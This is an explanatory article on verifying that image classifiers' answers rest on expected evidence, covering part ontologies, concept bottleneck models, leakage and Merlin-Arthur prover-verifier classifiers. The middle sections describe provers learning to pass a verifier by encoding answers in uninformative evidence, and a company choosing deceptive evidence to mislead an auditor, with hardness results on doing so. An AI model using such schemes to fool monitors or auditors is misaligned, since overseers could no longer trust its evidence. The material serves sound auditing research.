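# Checking that a model's conclusion is backed by the evidence that should be there

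## What it means to check for expected evidence

AI models can reach a right-looking answer for a bad reason. One remedy is to check for expected evidence. Someone lists in advance what must be present if an answer is correct, and the system rejects the answer when that evidence is missing. For "this is a bird", the list might include a beak, a wing and a tail. For a coding agent's claim that "all tests pass", it would include a record of the tests running.

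*UNMASK* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces a defence against attacks on image classifiers, using a photograph of a bicycle as its example. An attacker has changed the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier now outputs "bird", even though the wheels, frame and pedals are in plain view. The classifier outputs whichever label scores highest, without checking whether the image contains a beak. The defence adds a second model that only detects object parts. This model finds wheels, a frame and pedals, but a table of expected parts lists beak, wing and tail for "bird". The two lists have no parts in common, so the system rejects the label.

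The same mistake can happen without an attacker. If most bird photographs in the training data show sky, sky becomes a useful cue for "bird". Sky is then a spurious feature, meaning a property that goes with the right answer in the training data, but not because of what makes the answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the term statistically. Under its definition, a feature is spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond the genuine evidence during training, but adds none once the model is in use. This can disagree with the first definition, which is causal. If sky still accompanied birds wherever the classifier was used, only the causal definition would count it as spurious.

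Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured 194 public models that match images with captions. One test uses images of city cars and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. In comparisons where only model size varied, the larger models gained 2.6 points on ImageNet, a standard photo-classification test, but lost 4.2 points on the worst-scoring combination of car, background and object. The individual comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses, which suggests that size didn't help rather than that it hurt.

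A part is a visible component of an object, such as a wheel or a beak. A concept is any property with a name people understand that a model predicts on the way to its answer. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) gives the stripes of a zebra and the narrowed joint space of an arthritic knee as examples. A part reader is the model component that outputs whether a part is present and which variant it is. The ontology is the table that lists the parts or concept values each class must or may have. Expected evidence is a broader term for the parts, facts or records that must be present if a conclusion is correct, provided somebody stated them before judging the output.

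### What a missing beak proves

"If it is a bird, there is a beak" makes the beak necessary evidence. "If there is a beak, it is a bird" would make it sufficient evidence. It is easy to slide from one to the other, but they support different conclusions. The lack of necessary evidence can sink an answer, and its presence settles nothing. Sufficient evidence can establish an answer, and its absence settles nothing. (The second beak rule is also false. Turtles and octopuses have beaks.)

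Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, put both sorts of rule into a road-sign recogniser. A stop sign has to be an octagon, so an octagon detector supplies necessary evidence. The system scores each possible answer by adding the main classifier's weight if the answer agrees with the classifier, and each rule's weight if the answer does not break that rule. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score.

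Suppose the classifier has weight 2, the octagon rule has weight 3 (both invented for illustration), and the classifier outputs "stop sign". If the detector finds no octagon, "stop sign" scores 2 and "some other sign" scores 3, so the system rejects "stop sign" and gives "some other sign" a probability of about 73%. If the detector finds an octagon, the rule adds 3 to both scores, because an octagon contradicts neither answer. The scores are then 5 and 3, and the gap of 2 is the same as the classifier would produce alone.

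All of this assumes that the detector can tell when a part is absent, which a photograph seldom settles. If the detector finds no beak, the animal may not have one, but it may also have turned its head, a leaf may be in the way, the photographer may have cropped the picture, or the detector may have missed the beak. The rule that birds have beaks is therefore much weaker when the check applies it to pictures of birds.

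A careful part reader therefore needs a way to report that it has not seen a part without implying that the part is absent. But the visible parts alone may not be enough to identify the class. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-rendered birds in 50 classes, each with its own combination of beak, eye, wing, tail and foot. A perfect reading of the visible parts singles out one class in 97% of test images when the bird is complete, compared with 30% of images from which the dataset's makers had removed parts.

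The bicycle is an easy case because its visible wheels conflict with the answer "bird", whereas a beak that isn't visible may just be hidden. When part of an object may be out of view, evidence against an answer is much more reliable than a lack of evidence for it.

### Where the check sits

The least intrusive design runs a check beside the existing classifier without changing it. The classifier outputs a label, the part reader lists the parts it finds, and a comparison scores the overlap between that list and the ontology's row for the label. A common score divides the number of parts on both lists by the number on at least one. The bicycle scores 0 out of 6 as a bird. A real bird with its wing and tail showing but its beak behind a leaf scores 2 out of 3. A bird with only its tail showing scores 1 out of 3, so a cut-off of one half would reject it, while a lower cut-off would allow more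 occlusion.

This kind of check is attractive because it doesn't require retraining the classifier, though it doesn't change how the label is produced. The evidence can be something other than parts. For example, Mumuni and Mumuni's survey covers checks that flag objects unlikely to appear in the same scene, such as a bus and a toothbrush.

A second design rebuilds the classifier so that the answer can use only the predicted parts or concepts. The standard form is the concept bottleneck model of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A network g turns the image x into concept scores, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and a second function f turns those scores into the answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train it:

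- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and, separately, teaches f to predict the answer from the true concepts that people supplied. The function f first meets g's mistakes when the model is in use.
- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions, which lets f adapt to g's errors.
- Joint training adjusts f and g together to minimise the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. As λ shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential version.

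The choice of training method matters for anyone who wants to use the concepts as evidence. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) point out in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* that under sequential training, f may come to rely on an incorrect concept prediction to get the label right. Correcting the concept could then make the label wrong. Under joint training, g can also reshape the concepts to suit the label.

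On a task with 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee x-rays, none of the three was less accurate than an ordinary network. The joint model's lower error on birds is somewhat suspicious, because joint training leaves the most room for a concept score to carry extra information about the species, which is called leakage.

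Part-based classifiers have a similar two-stage form. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023), a segmenter scores every pixel as belonging to an object part or the background, producing one mask per part. A very small classifier then predicts the label from the masks alone. One variant shrinks each mask to a four-by-four grid. Another reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, two coordinates for its centre and two for its spread. Both stages train together on a weighted sum of the labelling and segmentation errors.

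Without the background mask, the sky can't affect the label directly. It can still affect it indirectly, because the segmenter processes the whole picture and the background can influence what it marks as a wing.

Neither of these two-stage models requires a beak, because the final stage is a learned function that will produce some class from almost any set of parts. A third design, by Ngo and colleagues, replaces that function with a decoder. A reader for each part reports either a variant or "unseen", and the decoder rules out every class whose row in the ontology conflicts with a reported variant. It gives an answer only if exactly one class remains.

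One test image shows a bird of class 3 with its tail removed. The tail reader outputs "unseen", and the other four parts fit both class 3 and class 22, so the decoder does not choose between them. Given the same image, a jointly trained concept bottleneck predicts a tail that is not in the picture and classifies the bird as class 22. For the bicycle, a decoder whose ontology included bicycles would rule out "bird" because of the wheels. A decoder with only birds in its table would have no row that fits a wheel and would give no answer.

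### Counting answers and errors

A system abstains when it gives no answer because the evidence is insufficient. A system that can abstain is described by two numbers instead of a single accuracy figure. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers. Certified risk is the share of wrong answers among those that passed the evidence check.

Suppose a system receives 200 photographs, answers 120 of them and gets 6 of those wrong. Its coverage is 60%, and its certified risk, the error rate among the photographs it answers, is 5%. If a looser check lets the system answer 180 photographs and it gets 18 wrong, coverage rises to 90% and certified risk to 10%. Which setting is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with handing the photograph to a person. Certified risk means little on its own, since a system that answers only one easy photograph out of 200 can have a certified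 risk of zero.

The same trade-off appears in systems that abstain when their confidence is low but have no evidence check. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the term "selective risk" for the error rate on the inputs a system answers. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier could keep this rate to about 1% by answering for 79% of the images. Allowing a rate of about 5% let it answer for 96%.

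A certificate, as Ngo and colleagues use the term, is a logical statement that only one class is consistent with the given part readings and ontology. It carries no statistical guarantee, although the word "certified" suggests one. Certified risk is how often such statements turned out to be wrong in a test.

### How a check can pass and still mislead

A model that reports which parts of an object are visible may be wrong. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 edited photographs, each missing one part that the object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout. They asked nine vision-language models, all released in 2026, whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, while human annotators did so for 98%. On the unedited originals, the models were right at least 94% of the time, so they can recognise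 a spout when it is there, but they seem to report what a kettle normally has even when the spout is missing.

The part reader's errors lean towards finding whatever is on the list, which is close to the worst bias it could have for checking for expected evidence. It probably would not report a beak on a bicycle, but the risk of reporting a part that isn't there is greater when the object nearly fits the label.

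If the ontology is wrong, even perfect part readings can lead to wrong answers. Ngo and colleagues derived a table for real traffic signs from the names of the sign classes. After comparing it with pictures of the signs, they had to correct 728 of its 2,000 entries. They also deliberately added errors to the FunnyBirds table. Certified risk rose from 0.5% to 4.4% with 5% of the entries wrong, and to 38% with 30% wrong. The decoder did not mostly abstain in response to the errors.

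The remaining failure is the hardest to spot. The part reader and the ontology are both right, but the classifier's answer does not depend on the parts shown. For example, a classifier might label a photo of a gull "bird" because of the sky behind it. The part reader correctly finds a beak and a wing, so the check passes. A check that runs alongside a classifier can catch this shortcut only when the shortcut produces a wrong label, as it might for a toy kite.

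A concept bottleneck closes off that route only if the concepts are the sole path to the answer. Koh and colleagues note that some models predict concepts but also connect the image directly to the answer, so editing a concept does not necessarily control the answer. Even a strict bottleneck can learn to report parts that aren't visible in the image. For their bird task, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a crow is labelled black-winged in training even when its wings aren't in the picture. A network can match those labels by recognising the crow from its head and inferring that its wings are black.

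## Theory: what a passed check can guarantee

A passed check can mislead, but two proofs show limits on how easily that happens, under assumptions that the proofs themselves cannot establish. For a system with a written ontology, Ngo and colleagues worked out how many part readings must be wrong before the system can certify a wrong class. For a system that picks its own evidence, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, worked out when that evidence must carry information about the answer.

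### The ontology as an error-detecting code

Engineers protect data on a noisy line by treating only some of the possible bit strings, called codewords, as valid messages. If noise flips a bit, the result is usually not a codeword, so the receiver can flag an error. The more positions in which two codewords differ, the more errors it takes to turn one into the other.

An ontology has the same structure. The codeword of a class is its row in the table. Here is an invented ontology with three classes of bird:

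| Class | Beak | Eye | Wing | Tail | Foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A claim is a variant that a part reader reports. The compatible set contains every class whose codeword allows all the claims, and the decoder certifies a class only when no other class is in the set.

Suppose the readers identify every part of a class C bird correctly. The beak, wing and foot claims each conflict with class A, and those three and the tail claim each conflict with class B. The evidence distance d(x) for an image x is the smallest number of claims that conflict with any rival class, so here it is 3. For a class A bird it is 1, because A and B differ only in the tail.

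The distance depends on the image as well as the class. If the beak and wing of the class C bird are out of view, only the foot excludes A, and d(x) drops from 3 to 1. Calculating d(x) requires only the claims and the table, so a system can print it beside every certificate without knowing the right answer.

Suppose the ontology is correct and contains the true class, but the decoder certifies a wrong class. The true class must then be one of the rivals that the claims excluded. Every claim that excluded it gives some part a variant that the true class does not have, so each of these claims is a misreading. At least d(x) claims exclude each rival, so a wrong certificate needs at least d(x) misreadings.

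Classes A and B are at distance 1, so misreading the tail of a class A bird is enough to produce a certificate for B. A certificate for C would take three misreadings, of the beak, wing and foot. If the readers get only the beak and wing wrong, no row fits and the decoder gives no answer, so the error is detected.

This argument doesn't use probabilities, so it holds whether misreadings are independent or share a cause. But it does need both conditions on the ontology. For example, a fourth class might match C except for its eye and be missing from the table. If the eye is out of view, the readers can get every visible part right, and the decoder will still certify C with a distance of 3.

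The argument also counts only misreadings that conflict with the true class. A reader might infer a hidden tail from the wing and happen to name the right variant. The certificate would then be correct, but part of its evidence would be a guess.

### From misreadings to probabilities

Putting a number on the risk takes two more assumptions. Suppose there are m claims, and that each is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the others. A wrong certificate with a distance of d or more needs at least d wrong claims. Any particular group of d claims is entirely wrong with probability at most ε^d, and there are C(m,d) ways to choose d claims out of m. Adding up these possibilities gives Ngo and colleagues' bound:

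P(the certificate is wrong and d(x) ≥ d) ≤ C(m,d) · ε^d

With five claims and a misreading rate of 2%, the bound for d = 1 is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Requiring one more claim against every rival (d = 2) lowers the bound to 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004, which is 25 times smaller.

The 0.004 is the probability that an image gets a certificate with a distance of at least 2 and that the certificate is wrong. It is not the certified risk, which also depends on how many certificates the system issues. Out of 1,000 photographs, 0.004 allows an average of four such wrong certificates. Four errors are a risk of 0.8% if the system issues 500 certificates at that distance, but 20% if it issues only 20.

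The bound also guarantees little about classes with close neighbours. A and B differ only in the tail, so a correct certificate for either can have a distance of at most 1, however good the photograph is.

Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose that in 2% of photographs a single cause, such as a shadow, makes both the beak reader and the wing reader fail. Both are then wrong 2% of the time, not the 0.04% that independence would imply. A reader that infers one part from another creates the same problem, because one mistake produces two misreadings. In tests, none of the 1,195 FunnyBirds certificates with a distance of at least 2 was wrong, but all 29 certificates at distance 2 for traffic signs absent from training were wrong.

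### Short explanations are fragile

In work on formal explanations, the goal is often to find a minimal set of claims that determines the answer. For the class C bird, "beak 2" is enough, because it excludes both A and B. This explanation is short, but a single misreading is enough to invalidate it.

Ngo and colleagues call an explanation k-tolerant if changing any k of its claims cannot make a rival fit. Each rival must therefore conflict with at least k + 1 of those claims. An explanation made up of the beak, wing and foot claims is 2-tolerant, because a rival could fit only if all three changed. An explanation that includes every claim has a tolerance of d(x) − 1.

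A minimal sufficient explanation always has a tolerance of zero. If any one claim is removed, the remaining claims no longer settle the answer, so some rival fits them. The removed claim must have been the only one excluding that rival. Replacing it with the rival's variant makes the rival fit every claim. Misreading any one claim can therefore let a rival fit, so a system that trims its evidence to the minimum loses its protection against misreading.

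Tolerating errors requires a longer certificate. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much longer for certificates made of training examples instead of parts. Suppose exactly one of ten lockers holds a parcel. Nine reports of empty lockers prove that the parcel is in the tenth. If one report may be wrong, each of the nine lockers needs a second report, which makes 18. In general, the paper shows that in the worst case a certificate that tolerates b bad examples must be at least b + 1 times as long as one that tolerates none. The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to a family of rules fixed in advance, much as the coding argument assumes that the true class is in the table.

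### When the system picks its own evidence

For many tasks nobody has written an ontology. A system can still show the evidence behind its answer, but it has to choose that evidence itself, and what it chooses may be unrelated to the class. Wäldchen and colleagues address this problem with an idea from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover supplies evidence and a verifier decides whether to accept it.

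Their classifier has three components. The helpful prover, Merlin, selects a small piece of the input, such as a limited number of pixels, to lead the verifier to the right class. The hostile prover, Morgana, selects a piece of the same input to lead the verifier to a wrong class. The verifier, Arthur, receives one piece with no indication of which prover selected it, and outputs a class or "don't know".

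The hostile prover is included because a helpful prover and a verifier that train together can learn to cheat. Suppose the task is to tell boats from islands, and every picture shows both sea and sky, so neither helps to tell the classes apart. During training, the helpful prover may still settle into selecting sea from every boat picture and sky from every island picture. The verifier then learns to output "boat" for sea and "island" for sky. It gets every picture right, so its accuracy doesn't reveal that the prover processed the whole picture and passed on the answer in code.

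A hostile prover can easily exploit it by selecting the sky in a boat picture, which makes the verifier output "island". Training penalises the verifier for this mistake until it answers "don't know" to both sea and sky. The helpful prover then gets no reward for its old selections, and further training pushes it towards selecting pieces that occur in only one class, such as a hull.

Completeness is the share of inputs for which the verifier gives the right class when shown the helpful prover's selection. Soundness is the share for which the verifier does not give a wrong class when shown the hostile prover's selection, so "don't know" counts as a success. The sea-and-sky scheme has 100% completeness and 0% soundness.

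Wäldchen and colleagues reproduced this kind of cheating with census records. They trained a verifier to accept only men, let the helpful prover show it one column of each record, and penalised the prover for showing the column "sex". When training ignored soundness, the prover showed education for men and working hours for women, and the verifier learned to tell them apart by which column it was shown. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, the prover showed "sex" despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, it again avoided that column, but completeness fell to 45%, which is close to chance.

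So the system could not discriminate and hide it at the same time. This result depended on removing two columns that strongly correlate with sex, "marital status" and "relationship". With those columns back in, the prover hid "sex", mostly showed "relationship", and completeness reached 71%. Under the theory this is not cheating, because the relationship column is informative about sex, but that doesn't settle whether a hiring system should be allowed to use it.

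### From two scores to a guarantee

A piece of evidence is informative if it narrows down the class. Precision measures this. When the helpful prover selects a piece from an input, the precision of that piece is the share of all inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the original input. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.5 means that the piece gives no information about the class, and a precision of 1 means that it determines the class.

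Precision translates into mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the class, measured in bits. If p is the average precision of the helpful prover's selections and H is the uncertainty before anyone sees the evidence, the average information is at least

H − H_b(p), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For two equally common classes, H is 1 bit. An average precision of 0.5 then guarantees 0 bits, 0.9 guarantees 0.53 bits and 0.99 guarantees 0.92 bits.

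Precision is hard to measure directly on complex images, because a patch large enough to identify an object will hardly ever occur twice in a dataset. Completeness and soundness only require running the three components on test data. The main theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues uses them to put a floor under precision:

p ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

Here ε_c is the shortfall in completeness and ε_s is the shortfall in soundness, each measured on the class where it is larger. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The other two quantities, κ and α, describe the data and the provers, and they make a great difference.

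Suppose the classes are equally common, completeness is 95% and soundness is 99%. With these scores fixed, the guarantee still depends on κ/α. If κ/α is 1, precision is at least 0.94, which guarantees 0.67 bits of information. If it is 6, the lower bound on precision falls to 0.89 and the guarantee to 0.50 bits. If it is 100, the lower bound is 0.44, which guarantees nothing because even worthless evidence has a precision of 0.5.

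The relative success rate, α, compares how often the hostile and helpful provers succeed on inputs that contain a piece of evidence the helpful prover uses. A weak hostile prover makes soundness look better than it is, and a small α corrects for this. On small tables, the hostile prover can try every option. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns from a census record with 14. An exhaustive search is infeasible for images.

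An artificial example from the same work shows that the hostile prover's task can be much harder than the helpful prover's. In one class, each image has a few lit pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Each of these images has a counterpart in the other class with the same lit pixels hidden among many more. For the first class, the helpful prover only has to select all the lit pixels. To fool the verifier with a counterpart image, the hostile prover would have to find a few pixels among many whose values add up to the total. This problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves it in every case unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. The verifier can therefore be right every time even though the evidence for the first class is worthless, since the same pixels also appear in the other class.

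### Fish and fruit

Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures a quirk of the data that can defeat even a perfect hostile prover. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 pictures of fish and fruit. The first class has six pictures with one fish each, all different, and one picture with six pieces of fruit. The second class has six pictures with one piece of fruit each and one picture with all six fish.

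The helpful prover selects a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, and the verifier answers accordingly. This strategy fails only for the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones the hostile prover can exploit. The failure rate is 2 in 14, so completeness and soundness are both about 86%.

Yet each fish appears in exactly two pictures, its own and the crowded one, and these belong to different classes, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information about the class. The same is true of each piece of fruit. The classifier still gets 12 of the 14 pictures right using these individually uninformative pieces of evidence.

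The calculation of κ uses only the pictures that contain fish. The second class has one such picture, which contains every fish. The first class has six, and each fish appears in only one of them. Any given fish is therefore six times as frequent among the fish pictures of the second class as among those of the first, so κ is 6. (In general, κ is an average of such ratios for the worst possible choice of class and features.) With κ = 6, α = 1 and both shortfalls at 1/7, the theorem guarantees a precision of at least 0.36. The actual precision is 0.5, so the bound is correct but useless.

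The problem is worse in larger versions of the example. With 99 kinds of fish and 99 kinds of fruit, completeness and soundness both rise to 99%, but the precision of each piece of evidence stays at 0.5. High completeness and soundness alone therefore guarantee nothing about the individual pieces of evidence.

They do show something about the evidence as a group. Six of the seven pictures with any fish in them belong to the first class, so "contains a fish" has a precision of 86%. An auditor could notice this pattern and treat the group as the evidence if the group has a name people understand, as fish do, but probably not if it is a collection of unrelated pixel patterns. Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not involve κ. If the verifier's failure rate against a perfect hostile prover is at most some level, we can set aside at most that share of the data so that the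 selected features completely determine the class in the rest. Here we would set aside the two crowded pictures.

κ cannot exceed the number of features in a single input, but that number can be large. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, where a feature is a cut-out of fixed size, the limit is about 784. If κ were that high, with α = 1 and completeness at 95%, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require the hostile prover to succeed on no more than about one input in 15,700. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the limit rises to 2^784.

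### How hard the gap is to exploit

A dataset may have a large κ without any prover finding the features that exploit it. Wäldchen and colleagues conjectured this in a 2022 preprint of their work, and Wäldchen (2023) proved a version of it in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*.

A company might want to hide what its classifier relies on from an auditor who measures completeness and soundness. It would look for the least informative evidence that still achieves acceptable scores. The proof shows that an efficient method for finding such evidence would also solve the known hard problem of finding the k people in a friendship network who have the most friendships with each other.

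In the classification task built from the network, each person becomes one image outside the class. Each friendship becomes two images inside the class and two possible pieces of evidence. The honest piece occurs only in those two images, so its precision is 1. The deceptive piece also occurs in the two friends' images, so its precision is 0.5. The soundness requirement lets the hostile prover succeed on at most k images outside the class. The company therefore faces the friendship problem again, because it wants to use as many deceptive pieces as possible while involving only k people.

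It follows that no efficient algorithm can find the most deceptive choice in every case, unless P = NP. Wäldchen also shows that, under a further conjecture about dense networks, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor much smaller than m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of possible pieces of evidence.

This is weaker protection than it may seem. The factor m^(1/8) grows slowly and is only 10 when there are 100 million possible pieces. The evidence can be more uninformative than the scores suggest, and that gap can grow in proportion to m. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so deception can still be easy on some datasets, such as fish and fruit, where anyone can find the deceptive scheme without a search. Wäldchen acknowledges both limits and points out that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, although trained networks do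 it routinely. The same discussion nonetheless concludes that the helpful prover's features will be "far from uninformative", which goes further than a worst-case theorem can support. A more practical obstacle to deception is that the scheme has to work on test data as well as on the training data that produced it.

### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

Nobody has a general way to measure κ or α. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both stay moderate, but write that they cannot currently confirm this for κ. They compared the bound with measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits, where small patches recur often enough to count, and precision never fell below the bound. This is encouraging, but digits are among the simplest images. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to concepts and to more than two classes, and also note that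 κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data.

The coding argument also has unmeasured assumptions. Part labels make it possible to measure the readers' average error rate, and Ngo and colleagues found rates between 0.57% and 0.81% for FunnyBirds. But the bound requires a rate that no reader exceeds, and one reader may be much worse than average. The system discards low-confidence claims and images with ambiguous parts, which can change how the remaining errors depend on one another. A test set that contains only the classes listed in the ontology also cannot show whether an unlisted class will turn up later.

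For anyone worried about spurious features, the most serious assumption is that the test data resemble the data in use. Wäldchen and colleagues separate two sources of error in the measured scores. The first is chance, which they can calculate. With 10,000 test images, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to each shortfall at 95% confidence. The second is the difference between the test images and the images the system will be used on, which cannot be detected from a test set.

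Suppose nearly every boat in the test set is on water, and hardly any other picture shows water. Water then has high precision, so the hostile prover finds few pictures in which to exploit it. Completeness and soundness are both high, and the helpful prover selects water as its evidence for "boat". The theory guarantees that a selected feature is probably either informative in real use or misrepresented in the test set. The two scores would be the same in both cases, but a person who sees the water can tell which it is, because people know that some boats are in dry docks and some lakes have no boats.

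## Probing trained models: whether a reported part was really seen

When a part reader correctly guesses a hidden tail, it produces the same report as if it had seen the tail, so its accuracy figures don't show which happened. To find out, researchers have to alter the picture or the model and see whether the report changes.

### Bicycles with missing parts

The simplest test is to show a part reader an object that lacks the part. For *Hallucination in Object Detection* (2021), Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles, the DelftBikes dataset, and labelled 22 parts in each as intact, damaged, absent or occluded. They trained three standard detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only the intact and damaged parts. On the other 2,000, they counted how many intact or damaged parts each detector found, and how many absent or occluded parts it reported anyway.

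| Detector | Present parts found | Missing parts reported | Missing parts reported in roughly the expected place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 92% | 32% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 99% | 79% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 77% | about 20% |

The last column counts a report only if its box and the annotators' box share at least half of their combined area. For absent parts, the annotators had to guess where the part would have been.

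Some of these reports may have been right, because "occluded" includes parts that are only partly covered. The paper also gives no minimum confidence for a report to count, so part of the gap between the detectors may come from how often each one outputs low-confidence guesses. Still, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet scored about the same on the usual accuracy measure for detectors, so that measure did not reveal the difference.

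RetinaNet would make a poor evidence check because, although it would rarely reject a complete bicycle, it would accept about four in five missing parts as present. A likely reason is that the bicycles are all in similar poses. When Kayhan and colleagues plotted the average position of every part, the positions formed the shape of a bicycle, so a detector can learn where a saddle belongs without learning to detect whether one is there. Luo and colleagues found the same bias in vision-language models from 2026.

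### Changing the rest of the picture

Another approach is to make a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence a model's report. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied these maps to models trained on CUB, the photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues also used. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar maps. A map that covers the beak is therefore weak evidence that the model used the beak, since the map for an unrelated concept may cover it too.

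Saliency methods are fragile, so Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues changed the pictures instead (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, 2024). They call a model local if its score for a concept depends only on the region of the picture that shows the concept.

One of their tests changes only the pixels outside that region, to move the score as much as possible. It used artificial pictures with a triangle or a square in each position, chosen independently so that one shape gives no clue about another. Every model identified the shapes perfectly, yet changing irrelevant pixels could move a concept score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer models. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. This shows that a model can depend on irrelevant pixels even when the training data offer no shortcut, but the altered pictures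 may not resemble real photographs.

A milder test blacks out one part of a real photograph. If the tail-colour score comes from the tail, hiding the tail should change it much more than hiding the beak. On CUB, hiding the relevant part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, barely more than the 0.107 from hiding an unrelated part. A change as small as 0.113 is not alarming in itself, because most of the 112 attributes are false for any given bird and their scores should stay near zero whatever is hidden. But it should be clearly larger than the change from hiding an unrelated part. In one example, the model's tail-colour prediction didn't change when a black patch covered the tail. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the gap was wider (0.144 against 0.095).

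Raman and colleagues also explain why high accuracy is no defence. Suppose that several known concepts can each signal the tail colour, that each signal is right with probability at least 1 − α, and that each occurs in at least a share β of pictures. With s such signals, they show that a predictor that never uses the tail can have an error rate of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

If the signals occur independently, the second term is the chance that none is present. With α = 0.02, β = 0.5 and six signals, the bound is 3.6%. Training that rewards only accuracy gives little advantage to a predictor that uses the tail.

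Guessing a hidden tail from the head is often sensible if the aim is to name the bird. But the guessed tail is no use as evidence, because it adds nothing to what the head already showed.

### What a score can carry besides its concept

Leakage is information in a concept score that helps predict the answer but does not belong to the concept. It is a different fault from a lack of locality, because a "black wing" score might depend only on the wing and still leak if it is slightly higher for ravens than for crows. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that training encourages leakage, because extra information in the scores lowers the error on the answer.

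*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which each data point is a position on a plane and belongs to one of four groups. The concept is true for the two upper groups and false for the two lower ones, and each pair contains one group from each class. The table shows the centre of each group. For simplicity, the soft score here is the sigmoid of the height, 1/(1 + e^(−height)), and the hard score rounds it to 0 or 1.

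| Height | Concept | Class | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | false | A | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | false | B | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | true | A | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | true | B | 0.88 | 1 |

The concept's value doesn't help predict the class, since each value occurs equally often with A and B. But a soft score near 0.12 or 0.73 indicates class A, and one near 0.27 or 0.88 indicates class B. In the experiment, a simple classifier predicted the class with 86% accuracy from soft scores and 50% from hard ones.

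*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a stranger case, in which a model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were false for every picture, but the model was still about 69% accurate. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 67% with soft scores and 50% with hard scores.

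They conclude that rounding removes leakage completely, which is too strong. According to Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, the 2021 paper found that hard scores leak as well, only less. A hard score can still be wrong in an informative way. If a reader wrongly reports a red wing for every crow and for no other bird, the mistake identifies crows. (Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe hard scores as the leakier kind, which is the reverse of what these experiments found.)

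Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage as conditional mutual information:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y stands for the answer, c for the true concept values, ĉ for the model's scores and H for uncertainty. In the four-group example, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the class. If the groups don't overlap, the soft score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

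For a real model, the uncertainties have to be estimated, so Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from c and another to predict it from both c and ĉ. They subtract the second classifier's average error (log loss) from the first's. On synthetic data, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the true leakage. It also depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the second classifier failed to decode the leaked information.

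### A bottleneck that lets everything through

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each score for containing everything needed to predict its concept but doesn't penalise extra information. In principle, a single score could encode the entire picture and still predict its concept perfectly.

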